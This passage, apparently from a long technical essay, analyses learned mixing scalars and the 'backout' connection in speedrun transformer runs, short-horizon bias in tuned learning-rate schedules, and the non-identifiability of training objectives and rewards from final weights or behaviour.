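The percentages depend on how one describes the sum. The later stream already contains the earlier one, so if the other scalars are 1, the result is (1 + λ) times the earlier stream, plus everything the layers in between added. With λ = 0.4, the connection gives the earlier stream 1.4 times the weight it would otherwise have, but removes nothing that the middle layers added.

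Training also cut each of the scalars on the connections around the middle layers by half or more from a high starting value, which is the opposite of what "skipping" suggests. Dial reports that the small track later replaced these scalars with gates that start at 0.18. Early training got worse but the final result improved, which he attributes to deeper pathways forming. Some of the skipping in Müller's run may therefore be left over from the starting value, although the switch to gates also changed how the connection strengths train.

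The scalar a changed most strikingly in layers 8 and 15, where it fell through zero late in training and ended negative. In layer 15, b made up almost 80% of the two scalars' combined size. Müller compares the last layer to word arithmetic such as "king − man + woman = queen", with the network computing the difference between the current token's embedding and the next token's. He suggests that layer 8 overwrites the output of layer 7, which has no attention and may contribute less than other layers.

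When a is zero in layer 15, the last layer receives nothing from the 15 layers before it. Müller found it remarkable that the validation loss showed no spike at that point. The speedrun script he used two months later measured validation loss only every 125 steps. If the August script did the same, a short spike could have fallen between two measurements.

### Two schedules that turn together

Müller compared the scalars with two schedules. The learning rate stayed constant for about 2,000 steps and then fell linearly to zero. The sequence length (here, how far back attention can reach) grew for about 2,000 steps, stayed constant for another 2,000 and grew again until the end.

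The scalars seemed to follow. Around step 2,000, the influence of `x` relative to `x0` stopped rising. Soon after step 4,000, `x0` overtook `x` in layer 14, and shortly after that `a` turned negative in layers 8 and 15. Müller asked whether the model handles longer sequences by relying more on the embeddings.

We can't tell from the change at step 2,000 whether the learning rate or the sequence length caused it, because both schedules change at that step. The change could also have happened simply because the model reached a certain stage of learning.

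The later changes may not be due to the sequence length, even though it is the only thing that changes course around step 4,000. The learning rate is falling the whole time and is about half its initial value by then. A number that drifts steadily can also cross zero without a trigger. If a is 0.45 at step 2,000 and falls by 0.1 every 500 steps, it turns negative at step 4,250 even if nothing happens at step 4,000.

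Müller's main plots make such a drift look more abrupt than it is, because they divide each scalar by the combined size of a and b. Suppose b stays at 0.1. A fall in a from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers its share from 80% to 75%, while an equal fall from 0.1 to 0 lowers it from 50% to zero. Müller recognises that the irregular curves in layers 8 and 15 come from the zero crossing.

The learning rate could also affect the scalars indirectly. In the equilibrium described by Kosson and colleagues, a lower learning rate leads to smaller weight matrices, which can change the size of each layer's output to the residual stream. The scalars might then shift only to compensate for that change, as the Falcon team's multipliers did. Separating these explanations would take several runs in which the two schedules change at different steps.

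### Why a scalar has no fixed meaning

Even a scalar that takes the same value in every run can be hard to interpret, because neighbouring weights can absorb its scale and its sign:

0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6

−0.25 × (−8) × 3 = 6

In each line, the first number is the learned scalar, the second is a neighbouring weight and the third is the incoming signal. Both networks produce the same output, but someone who saw only the scalars would report that the first network halves the signal and the second reverses it.

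In most of the middle layers in Müller's run, one scalar multiplies the value vectors of attention and does nothing else. These scalars ended at around 6 or 7, and Müller writes that the model "really likes" to scale the values this way. But scaling the matrix that produces the values by the same factor would have the same effect, so the scalar's size doesn't measure how much the model relies on attention. It may compensate for a matrix that the optimiser keeps small. The same layers have a second scalar that the network never uses, which still had its starting value at the end of training.

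Normalising the mix ax + bx0 removes any factor that the scalars a and b share. If x = (1, 0) and x0 = (0, 1), then a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 give (0.8, 0.6), while a = 8 and b = 6 give (8, 6). Dividing either mix by its length gives (0.8, 0.6). In the middle of a network, the factor does not cancel completely, because the mix also continues along the residual stream without normalisation. If a and b were ten times larger, later layers' additions would be much smaller by comparison, unless they also grew tenfold.

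Normalisation preserves the ratio of the two scalars, but interpreting that ratio requires the lengths of the vectors. If a is 0.2, b is 0.8 and x is eight times as long as x0, the stream contributes 1.6 and the embedding 0.8, in units of x0's length. The embedding then supplies a third of the mix, although b is 80% of the sum of the scalars.

In layer 0, even the ratio is meaningless. No earlier layer has changed the stream, so x and x0 are the same vector and the mix is (a + b)·x0. Müller found that the two scalars were almost identical in this layer. Their equality doesn't mean that balance lowers the loss, just as it doesn't in the two-weight network that computes a + b.

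Reversing the sign of the residual stream from the mix in layer 8 up to the mix in layer 15 makes the negative values of a in both layers positive without changing the network's output for any input. This requires negating the matrices that read from or write to that part of the stream, and every scalar that brings in the embedding or an earlier stream.

Müller knows that other weights can make up for a reversed sign in a finished network. He argues that the crossing still matters because the weights had adapted to a positive *a* for most of the run. He has a point, since *a* had to pass through zero to become negative, and no other weight can recover a signal that the network multiplies by zero. The crossing therefore shows that the computation changed for a time, but the final sign is much weaker evidence of what the layers compute now.

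### Slopes that were there from the start

A plot of trained scalars can also show values that the developer chose. Wang's *Nanochat* describes a later training program by Karpathy that uses the same mixing formula. In nanochat, a starts at 1.15 in the first layer and falls evenly to 1.05 in the last, while b falls from 0.20 to 0.05.

Suppose that b starts at 0.20 in the first layer and falls to 0.05 in the last, and that training raises it by 0.10 in every layer. The final values then run from 0.30 down to 0.15. This slope comes entirely from the initialization, but someone who saw only the final values could conclude that the model had learned to use the embedding less in deeper layers. Plotting the change in each scalar since the start of training would avoid this mistake.

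The slope still has some connection to the loss. According to Wang, the project's log records that b originally started at zero and that the declining values worked better. The developers chose the slope through a search over designs before training began, so it is evidence about which starting point helps, not about where gradient descent later moved the values.

### The backout hypothesis

A scalar that starts at zero avoids this problem. In October 2025, Müller described such a scalar in another post as snimu, after it had helped him set a record on the medium track. Just before the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores, he added a second vector:

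output = p·norm(x) + q·norm(x₁₁)

Here x is the stream after the last layer, x₁₁ is the stream after layer 11, and "norm" scales each to a standard length. Training starts with p = 1 and q = 0. With this change, the model reached the target in 5,550 steps instead of 5,590, saving about 8.5 seconds out of 23 minutes.

Over 22 runs, p ended at 0.802 on average and q at −0.279. The values followed almost the same smooth path in every run, so q's negative sign is not left over from its starting value or an accident of one run.

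Dial proposed an explanation, which Müller calls the backout hypothesis. Whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until the end, so it both gives later layers context and feeds directly into the prediction. Material that is useful as context may interfere with the prediction. A negative q would let the network subtract, or "back out", some of that material once later layers have used it. Since x₁₁ is the running total after 12 layers, this would remove part of everything written up to that point, not only layer 11's contribution.

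The main rival explanation is that x₁₁ helps because it contains information that the final vector lacks. In that case, the new connection supplies that information to the prediction, and the minus sign has no special significance.

In a narrower version of the backout hypothesis, only the current token's embedding is harmful. Müller had already tried adding this embedding, x0, to the final vector with a learned scalar, and the loss rose. The scalar could become negative, so subtracting the embedding alone doesn't seem to be enough.

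### What the tests could distinguish

Müller trained several variants for 5,590 steps and averaged five runs of each. He had only one run of the record design at that length. The table compares each result with the old baseline, which lacks the new connection.

| Change | If the connection subtracts early material | If it supplies information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the gradient from the connection to layer 11 | Worse, as early layers can't adapt to the subtraction | Worse, as they can't learn to predict through it | Worse than the old baseline |
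| Apply tanh to x₁₁ | Part of the gain disappears | Part of the gain may disappear | About equal to the old baseline |
| Apply ReLU to x₁₁ | The gain disappears | Part of the gain may survive | Much worse than with tanh |
| Apply ReLU, then a trained linear layer | The gain disappears | Much of the gain may return | About equal to the old baseline |
| Fix p at 1 | Little change, if q can adjust | Little change, if q can adjust | Clearly worse, with q between −0.52 and −0.58 |

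Blocking the gradient leaves the formula unchanged, but the early layers no longer receive a training signal through the new connection. Under the backout hypothesis, they still receive a signal through the later layers that pushes them to help with the prediction, but no signal to adjust for the network subtracting part of their output. Under the rival explanation, they cannot learn to make x₁₁ more informative. Müller saw "two possible ways to interpret this, both contradictory" and said he could no longer tell which was more plausible. The result also fits a third idea, that the connection helps mainly by giving early layers a shorter path to the loss.

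The next two tests change x₁₁ so that the network can't subtract it exactly. One applies ReLU, which replaces every negative entry with zero, and the other applies tanh, which keeps the signs but squeezes every entry between −1 and 1. Müller reasoned that if the model still did well, x₁₁ must be helping through its own prediction. The plain connection did best, tanh came second and ReLU last, which he took as evidence that a partial ability to subtract is better than none.

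The same ranking would follow if x₁₁ supplied information, because both functions destroy some of that information. ReLU maps both −1 and −3 to 0, and tanh maps both 3 and 6 to nearly 1. The ReLU model could also have matched the old baseline by keeping q at 0 and p at 1. It ended up much worse, so the test partly measured how well training handled the altered connection.

The added linear layer is a fairer test of the rival explanation because it gives the model many extra weights to extract something useful from x₁₁. The loss only returned to the old baseline, which Müller called "pretty strong evidence" for backout. However, the linear layer receives the vector after ReLU has removed the negative entries, so the useful information may already be gone. Müller acknowledges that he didn't try tanh with a linear layer or record how similar the altered vectors were to the original x₁₁.

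With p fixed at 1 to test the effect of scale, Müller expected q to adjust until the two vectors had the same relative strength as before. Instead, the ratio of q to p was between −0.52 and −0.58, compared with −0.35 in the record runs. He attributes the worse loss to a final vector that is too far from the standard length, and notes that the absolute values of the weights in the record runs, 0.802 and −0.279, add up to roughly 1.

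This explanation is hard to reconcile with the backout hypothesis. When q is negative, the length of the result equals the sum of the two scalars' sizes only if the vectors point in opposite directions, but backing out early material requires them to point partly in the same direction. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, the record's mix has 0.71 times the standard length, and the mix with p = 1 and q = −0.55 has 0.87 times. The variant that performed worse would then be closer to the standard length. Müller also tried renormalising the mix to restore its length, but this didn't help either, although he compared only single runs.

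### When a minus sign means subtraction

The same cosine similarity, c, determines the effect of a negative q. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the component of the final vector along x₁₁ is 0.802c before the network adds the second term and 0.802c − 0.279 afterwards.

| Similarity c | Component before | Component after | Effect of the negative scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.12 | Removes most of it |
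| 0 | 0 | −0.28 | Introduces a new component |
| −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.68 | Strengthens a negative component |

Müller's post gives the scalars but not the similarity, so any row could be the true one. His August run is a reason to take the last row seriously. In that run, a was negative in layer 15, which reverses the sign of everything that earlier layers had put in the stream. If the same happened in the record models, the direct contribution of x₁₁ would reach the end with a minus sign, and a negative q would reinforce it. The last layers also write to the stream, so only measuring the similarity would show which row is true.

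Müller also tried mixing between 2 and 13 layers into the output, each with its own scalar. He had wondered whether the last few layers would have positive scalars, because they make the prediction, and the earlier layers negative ones. Instead, the last few layers had strongly negative scalars, while layer 11's scalar was now positive on average.

This reversal doesn't refute the backout hypothesis, because the streams after neighbouring layers are probably very similar. If two vectors are nearly equal, scalars of −0.5 and +0.2 have almost the same effect as −0.3 on one of them alone. The loss then determines the sum of the scalars but barely constrains their individual values, so the sign of one layer's scalar doesn't reliably show whether the network is removing that layer's contribution.

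An earlier experiment gives some support to the rival explanation. Müller concatenated an earlier stream with the final vector instead of adding it, so the output matrix had separate weights for each. For some layers, this gave a clearly lower loss than the weighted sum, although it was too slow for the contest. The larger matrix explains only part of the gain, because concatenating the final vector with a copy of itself helped much less. Separate weights let the network subtract some features of the early stream and use others for prediction, so both explanations could be partly right.

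Dial reproduced the improvement on the small track, where the model subtracts a multiple of the stream after layer 8 and then normalises the result. He reports that it learns to remove 50% of what the first two-thirds of the layers contributed. The improvement in this second model is good evidence that the connection helps. The 50% figure is accurate only if the later mixing scalars leave the early layers' contribution at its original strength. If they have already halved it, subtracting half of the original removes all of it.

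Müller considers the backout hypothesis "very likely to be true". His runs are convincing evidence that the connection lowers the loss and that q becomes negative, but weaker evidence of why, because most of the tests also impede the mechanism that the rival explanation proposes. A more direct test would measure the similarity between x₁₁ and the final vector, then remove the early material from a trained model and see whether the predictions improve. The final normalisation has to be recomputed after the removal, because the vector's length changes. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that keeping the old normalisation factor, a common shortcut, misestimated the direct effects of attention heads in GPT-2 Small by about 50% on average.

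## What a tuned learning-rate schedule reveals about its goal

The scalars in Müller's run changed while the learning rate fell to zero on a schedule that people had chosen before training began. Developers often try several schedules and keep the one with the lowest loss, and some researchers use a program to do the search. The winning schedule is evidence about what the search rewarded. It usually decays the learning rate, shrinking it over the run. Training may need small steps to reach a low final loss, but a search that measures loss only a short way ahead also produces decay, even when a slower decay would give a lower final loss.

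### Tuning with an outer loop

In meta-optimisation, an inner procedure trains a network with a given schedule for a set number of steps, called the horizon. An outer procedure measures the resulting loss, adjusts the schedule to lower it and repeats the inner training. This can take thousands of adjustments, each of which requires a whole inner run, so researchers usually make the horizon far shorter than the run they care about.

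Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that this shortcut favours learning rates that are too small. They analysed the bias on a quadratic loss with noisy gradients. Each direction in the space of weights has a curvature h, which sets how steeply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value. A is the average squared distance from that value. Each batch of data points to a slightly wrong best value, and s is the variance of that error. One step of SGD with learning rate α changes A to

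A′ = (1 − αh)²A + α²h²s

The first term is what remains of the old error, and the second is the noise that the step adds. Apart from a constant that no choice of weights can remove, the loss is half the sum of hA over all directions. Substituting A′ into this sum and setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives the greedy rate, the one that makes the loss lowest after the very next step:

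α = Σh²A / Σh³(A + s)

Steep directions dominate both sums because curvature is squared in the numerator and cubed in the denominator. If two directions have equal errors but curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the steep one contributes 10,000 times as much to the numerator.

### One steep direction and one flat one

With those two curvatures, and with A and s starting at 1 in both directions, the first greedy rate is 1.0001/2.000002, or almost exactly 1/2. This step halves the squared error in the steep direction, and the next rates are about 1/3, 1/4, and so on. The squared error in the flat direction falls much more slowly, by about 0.5% per step at a rate of 1/4 and only 0.02% at 1/100.

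With the rate held at 0.5 for 800 steps, the steep direction's squared error settles at 1/3, where each step adds as much noise as it removes. The flat direction's error shrinks by about 1% per step. Applying the greedy rule from then on gives rates of 1/4, 1/5 and so on, down to 1/203 at step 1,000. The table leaves out the constant part of the loss.

| Schedule | Steep direction, final A | Flat direction, final A | Final loss |
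|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy throughout | 0.0010 | 0.88 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for 800 steps, then greedy | 0.0049 | 0.0026 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 for 400 steps, then greedy | 0.0017 | 0.019 | 0.0009 |

Holding the learning rate for 800 steps before decaying it gives a final loss about half that of the greedy schedule, and holding it for 400 steps gives less than a fifth. But at step 800, just before its decay starts, the 800-step schedule has a loss of about 0.17, more than 30 times the greedy schedule's 0.005, so a search that stopped there would reject it.

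All three schedules lower the same loss on the same data, and all three decay. The greedy schedule decays immediately only because the search that produced it had a horizon of one step, so it would be wrong to conclude from its curve that the goal requires tiny learning rates from early on.

### Short horizons in larger problems

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a quadratic problem with 1,000 directions. They chose the learning rate and momentum at every step to minimise the loss after 250 steps, and reached a loss of 4.25. The greedy schedule reached 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best fixed settings.

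The bias arises only when there is noise and the curvatures are unequal. If every direction has the same curvature and noise, the greedy learning rate is also the best one in the long run. Without noise, choosing the learning rate and momentum greedily is also optimal, and in the 1,000-direction problem the resulting schedules were nearly flat.

To test a neural network, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits with a learning rate of

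α₀ / (1 + t/5000)^β

at step t, and tuned α₀ and β for horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. A larger β means faster decay. The best β for the shortest horizon was more than 100 times the best β for the longest. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule tuned for 100 steps had a training loss more than 1,000 times as high as the schedule tuned for the full length.

They also adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, and it soon fell so low that progress became very slow. When they kept the network and loss the same but used a single batch for all five steps, which removed the noise from the lookahead, the learning rate instead grew until training became unstable.

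A long horizon doesn't help if the outer procedure computes its gradient from short pieces of the run. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) describes an outer procedure that started Adam close to its best learning rate, 0.001. With severely truncated gradients, the procedure lowered the rate and made the outer objective worse, because those gradients tended to point the wrong way. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (2021) gives a one-parameter toy problem where the gradient has the wrong sign when computed over short stretches. Optimization failed with stretches of 1 or 10 steps but worked with 100. A method designed to avoid truncation bias also worked. In such cases, the written outer objective is a poor guide to what the search favours.

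### Schedules inside learned optimisers

Some researchers replace the whole update rule with a small neural network, which takes a weight's gradient and outputs a change to that weight. An outer procedure trains this learned optimiser. Any schedule it has is hidden in its internal state.

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained such optimisers on four tasks, including linear regression and digit classification. They froze an optimiser's internal state and plotted the change it made to a weight against the gradient it received. Ordinary gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. The learned optimisers' curves flattened out for large gradients. This is a soft form of gradient clipping, a standard way to limit step size. How much an optimiser used the flat part depended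 on the task.

To look for momentum, they found states that stay put when the gradient is zero and approximated the optimiser's behaviour near them with linear equations. These equations split into independent parts, each of the form

v′ = βv + αg + constant

where g is the gradient. Apart from the constant, this is the formula for momentum. In one optimiser trained on linear regression, a single part dominated, and its α and β matched the best hand-tuned settings. Running that part alone reproduced the full optimiser almost exactly. This is strong evidence for the reading, but only for an optimiser that performed no better than momentum. With more training, the learned optimiser overtook momentum, and its behaviour was no longer that simple.

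Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested for schedules by feeding the optimiser gradients of zero. The weights then should not move, but the internal state can still drift. In two of the four tasks, this drift changed the slope of the update, so the effective learning rate rose and then fell. The optimiser had therefore learned a schedule that advances with each step even without information from the gradients. The digit optimiser also used different rates for different layers, but the researchers call this finding "correlative, not causal", because the optimiser may have been responding to something else that varies between layers.

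These tests show that the schedules exist but not why they help. The outer objective was the average loss over the inner run (200 steps, according to the paper's appendix). Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed the gradient through the whole run, which avoids truncation bias, but averaging the loss still rewards early progress. On linear regression, ordinary momentum kept lowering the loss late in the run and still scored worse than the learned optimiser. A decay learned under this objective is therefore weak evidence about the best way to reach a low final loss. The noise mechanism of Wu and colleagues doesn't directly explain the decay either, since the linear regression problems had no gradient noise.

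### Why the final loss can call for decay

Optimisation theory offers a rival explanation of decay that doesn't involve a short-sighted search. For a fixed number of steps, theorists look for the schedule that guarantees the lowest loss at the last step. The guarantee covers every convex loss (one whose surface never curves downwards) with gradients up to a given size.

Zamani and Glineur (2023), in *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods*, studied the case without noise. With the best constant step size, they bound the gap to the lowest possible loss after N steps by

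BR · √(1 + log(N)/4) / √(N + 1)

where B limits the size of the gradients and R the distance from the start to the best weights. They also give a method that removes the factor √(1 + log(N)/4), and its guarantee exactly matches the known limit on what any method can guarantee for these problems. At 50,000 steps this factor is about 1.9, so the guarantee for a constant rate is roughly half as good as the best one.

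*Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements* (2023) extends the result to noisy gradients and shows that a learning rate falling linearly to zero achieves the best possible guarantee. The reason is related to averaging. Suppose SGD runs at a constant rate γ for T steps and returns the average of all the points it visits. The gradient at step t affects only the later points, a fraction 1 − t/T of the total, so it is scaled by γ(1 − t/T) in the average. Linear decay scales each gradient by about this amount directly, so it cancels noise without storing and averaging old weights.

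The guarantee concerns the worst loss surface in a broad class, so linear decay may not be best for any particular one. In the two-direction example, a learning rate that falls linearly from 0.2 to zero ends at a loss of about 0.0038. That is lower than the greedy schedule's loss but about four times the loss from first holding the rate at 0.5 for 400 steps. *Exact Last-Iterate Bounds and Optimal Stepsizes for Proximal Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that even in the worst case, for a related class of problems, linear decay's guarantee matches the best one only in its leading term. In one special case, the optimal schedule makes its last two steps equal, while linear decay makes the second-to-last step twice as large as the last.

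In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that a convex bound closely resembles real loss curves, even though language models don't have convex losses and developers usually train them with Adam instead of SGD. They compared the bound with the training of a 210-million-parameter language model under two common schedules. One follows a cosine curve down to a low value, and the other, known as warmup-stable-decay, rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls. Under the second schedule, both the loss and the bound drop suddenly when the learning rate starts to fall.

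The bound also predicts that the best peak learning rate is about twice as high for a run that decays linearly from the start as for one that decays only in the last 20%. In a model with 124 million parameters, the measured ratio matched almost perfectly, and decaying from the start lowered the best loss from 2.9660 to 2.9535. Schaipp and colleagues also used the bound to set the learning rate when extending a training run. For a run made twice as long, the bound gives a constant rate of 52.5% of the old value, and this reduction improved the loss by about as much as 6% more training would.

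These predictions could have failed, so they are better evidence than a resemblance between two curves. But Schaipp and colleagues say they can't explain why a convex theory fits so well, and the bound can't account for differences between optimisers.

### Searching over whole runs

Searches that score schedules at the end of the intended run also produce schedules that decay. Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026) first studied a linear regression problem in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, where they could calculate the average final loss of any schedule. They optimised all 1,000 learning rates separately, without requiring neighbouring ones to be similar. The resulting schedule was smooth, stayed high for most of the run and fell sharply at the end, much like the better schedules in the two-direction example.

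They then trained millions of small image classifiers and language models with random schedules. In one family of schedules, the learning rate could rise or fall at any point, but the best schedules still raised it first (a warmup) and then lowered it. The search covered this family poorly, so the exact shapes it found there are unreliable. In the other families, the warmup took 10–30% of the run and a gentle decay took the rest. The best shapes reached a training error of 6.3–6.4% on images, compared with 9.2% for a cosine schedule, and the gains in language modelling were smaller.

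Picking the best of many random schedules can make the winner look better than it is. In the regression problem, the winning schedules at first seemed to beat the calculated optimum, which no schedule can do on average. When Naganuma and colleagues retested them with 1,000 random seeds, all of them were slightly worse than the optimum.

The best schedule also depended on settings unrelated to the goal. With stronger weight decay, the best schedules kept the learning rate high for longer. Naganuma and colleagues tested each winning schedule under the other weight-decay settings to check that these differences weren't just chance. With a weight decay of 0.01, the schedule selected for that value gave an image error of 40.6%, while the one selected without weight decay gave 53.2%. The point at which a tuned schedule lowers the learning rate may therefore reflect the weight decay as much as the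 loss.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, derived the best schedule from a model with two parts. The error that remains to be learned shrinks as the learning rates add up, and each step injects noise in proportion to the square of its rate, which later steps gradually erase. If the importance of the jth feature falls as j to the power −q, the best decay over N steps follows

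(1 − z/N)^(2q − 1)

at step z. For easy tasks, this decay starts at once. For hard tasks, the learning rate stays at the highest stable value for most of the run, because the model needs as much total learning as it can get, and the same form of decay follows at the end.

Experiments with neural networks matched the direction of this prediction. A network that sorted images into 100 classes did best when the decay took 40% of the time after warmup, while one that only separated animals from everything else did best when the decay took all of that time. However, the experiment used only three runs per setting and the same peak learning rate for both tasks. Schaipp and colleagues found that a fixed peak rate can make a shorter decay look better than it would after full tuning, so part of the difference might come from the shared peak rate suiting one task better than the other.

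A third approach fits a formula for the loss to a few real runs, then searches for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) predicts the loss under new schedules from at most three pretraining runs, and the schedule found this way beat cosine. According to Li and colleagues, that schedule also holds the learning rate constant for most of the run before decaying it.

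### Telling a short search from a need to decay

These whole-run studies agree that the learning rate should be low at the end of training, but they disagree about when it should start to fall. A decay at the end therefore isn't evidence of a short-sighted search, and an early decay is only weak evidence, because linear decay and the best schedule for easy tasks both lower the rate from the start.

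How the schedule changes with the length of the run is more informative. The greedy rates in the two-direction example are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whether training lasts 100 steps or 10,000. A schedule tuned for the final loss should lengthen with the run. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, no fixed sequence of falling rates can achieve the best rate of improvement as runs get longer, even if the developer rescales the sequence for each length. In Naganuma and colleagues' language-model experiments, the warmup took about the same fraction of the run at every length they tried, and the decay became gentler in longer runs.

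The most direct experiment keeps the final run the same and lengthens only the horizon of the search. If the new schedule decays more slowly and ends at a lower loss, the shorter horizon had made the old one decay too quickly. When repeating the search would take too much compute, an experimenter can hold the learning rate high for longer in the middle of the run and then lower it to the same final value. A lower final loss would show that the goal did not require the early decay. If a constant rate, set to its own best value, ended lower still, the final decay would also be unnecessary. However, constant schedules did worst in all three problems that Naganuma and colleagues studied.

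These comparisons depend on when the measurement is made, because a high learning rate looks bad until it is lowered. Wu and colleagues showed this by comparing fixed learning rates on their quadratic problem after various numbers of steps. Low rates appeared better at first, but higher rates appeared better when they added 50 steps of decay to each run before measuring.

Measuring progress separately in steep and flat directions distinguishes short-horizon bias from a well-timed decay better than removing the gradient noise would. Short-horizon bias depends on noise, but much of the benefit of a well-timed decay also comes from suppressing noise, so a schedule that became flat once the noise was removed would fit both explanations. In the quadratic problem, the greedy schedule quickly reduced the error in the steepest directions and then left the flattest ones almost untouched, while the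 schedule optimised for the final loss did the reverse at first. If a tuned schedule leaves large errors in flat directions that a longer period at a high rate would remove, its early decay came from the search.

An experimenter could train two versions of a learned optimiser that differ only in their outer objective, with one minimising the average loss and the other the final loss. Feeding both versions gradients of zero would then show whether their internal schedules differ.

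## Recovering an objective from weights alone

Testing what a tuned schedule was for takes more training runs, but an outsider often has only the finished weights. Different objectives can lead to exactly the same weights, and then no analysis of those weights can tell the objectives apart. An outsider who can narrow down the possibilities in advance can still learn a good deal from the weights about how training went.

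### One weight, three histories

Suppose that a network has a single weight, w, which starts at zero and ends at 0.5. At least three procedures give this result:

| What training lowers | When it stops | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| ½(w − 1)² + ½w² | At the minimum | 0.5 |
| ½(w − 0.5)² | At the minimum | 0.5 |
| ½(w − 1)² | After 69 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 | 0.5 |

In the top row, the weight that best fits the data is 1, but an equally strong penalty on large weights halves it to 0.5. In the middle row, the best-fitting weight is 0.5 and there is no penalty. In the bottom row, the best-fitting weight is 1 again, but training stops halfway there.

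An observer who knows that training converged can rule out the bottom row, because the loss still has a slope of −0.5 at that point. Convergence means only that the gradient of the effective objective is close to zero. For a target T and a penalty of strength λ, this gives

(w − T) + λw = 0, so w = T / (1 + λ)

A weight of 0.5 is consistent with T = 0.5 and λ = 0, T = 1 and λ = 1, T = 2 and λ = 3, and infinitely many other pairs. If either T or λ is known, the weight determines the other.

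After plain gradient descent with weight decay has converged, the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight should equal −λ times that weight, where λ is the weight decay coefficient and is the same for every weight. Each weight gives one equation, so an observer who has the loss and the data has a billion equations for a network with a billion weights, more than enough to find λ. If no single λ fits, either something else affected the weights or training hadn't converged.

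If the loss is unknown, the extra equations help much less, because an unrestricted loss can have as many unknowns as there are weights. A loss that is flat everywhere fits any result. So does a loss that measures distance from the final weights, since it is lowest where training ended. Neither explains anything, but they can be ruled out only with outside knowledge, such as that the developer was training a language model to predict text.

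### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Researchers met the same problem when they tried to infer rewards from behaviour. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from the policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) hoped this method could reveal what a natural system optimises. They described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and found that it always includes useless ones, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal just as a flat loss makes all weights equally good.

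Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb for choosing among the rewards that fit. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes one of them, a penalty that favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. A rule like this selects a reward, but the behaviour gives no reason to think that the true reward is simple in this way.

Some of the alternatives look nothing like the original. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state and adds

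γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The discount γ sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later.

For example, an agent starts in room A, next to room B, which has an exit. The original reward is 1 for leaving through the exit and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.5, a potential of 2 in room B and 0 elsewhere gives the following rewards:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
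|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 1 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −1 |
| B to A | 0 | −2 |
| B to exit | 1 | −1 |

The shaped reward has the same best plan as the original, although it seems to describe an agent that wants to reach room B and dislikes the exit. Walking straight out earns 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under the original reward and 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 under the shaped one. Entering B and staying there forever earns 0 under both. The potential of each state is added to the total when the agent arrives, and the same discounted amount is subtracted when it leaves. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so shaping changes every plan's total by the same amount.

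### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for whether an ambiguity is harmful. Let f(R) be what the observer sees when the true reward is R, and g(R) what the observer wants to know. The observation is sufficient if, for any two rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

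Potential shaping passes this test if the observer only wants to find the best policy, because it preserves the best policies in every environment. Other ambiguities fail it when the environment changes. Suppose that pulling a lever flips a fair coin, and that a safe alternative gives a reward of 0.5. One reward function gives 1 for either side of the coin, and another gives 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Both average 1, so the agent pulls the lever under either function. If the coin comes up heads only 10% of the time, the lever still averages 1 under the first function but only 0.2 under the second, so an agent with the second function should choose the safe alternative.

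Training does not constrain rewards for events that cannot happen in the training environment. In the game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, no agent could reach the end without passing the coin, so training provided no evidence about what an agent should do in that case. This ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting behaviour on the same levels, but it does for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere.

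Skalse and colleagues also prove that ambiguity in an observation carries over to anything computed from it. So if two objectives lead to the same weights, the network's activations and behaviour can't be used to tell them apart either, because both follow from the weights and the inputs. But weights can reveal differences in training history that don't show up in behaviour. For example, the network that multiplies its input by a + b behaves identically with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 as with two weights of 0.5, and only the weights show that the two runs differed.

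More varied observations can also help identify an objective. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. The worse an action is, the less often such an agent chooses it, so its choices show how much better one action is than another, but its behaviour in a single setting still fits many rewards. Observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. For networks, the closest equivalent is a set of training runs that share a loss but differ in other respects.

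### A goal and a planner

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. An agent that loses every game of chess could be a strong player who wants to lose or a player who wants to win and reliably picks the worst move. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises this ambiguity by splitting an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which takes a reward and returns a policy. The observer sees only the policy p(R).

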